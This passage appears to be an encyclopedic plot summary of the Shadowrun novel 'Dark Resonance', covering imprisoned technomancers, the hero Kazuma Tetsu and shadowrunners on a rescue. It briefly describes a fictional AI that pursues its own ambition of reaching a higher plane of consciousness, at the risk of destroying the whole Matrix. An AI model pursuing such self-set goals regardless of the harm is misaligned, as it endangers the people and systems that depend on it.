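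The novel *Dark Resonance* treats the two groups less evenly. Technomancers are still being locked up, but they now have a hero and rescuers, while the AI has neither. According to Asmodee Canada's listing (2025), the hero, Kazuma Tetsu, is a technomancer searching for his missing sister. An AI decides to use the Resonance realms, places in the Matrix that technomancers can enter, to reach a higher plane of consciousness, an ambition much like that of Deus. A group of imprisoned technomancers opens a way there, which could destroy the whole Matrix. Shadowrunners, including two or so members of JackPoint, set out to free the prisoners and prevent the disaster.
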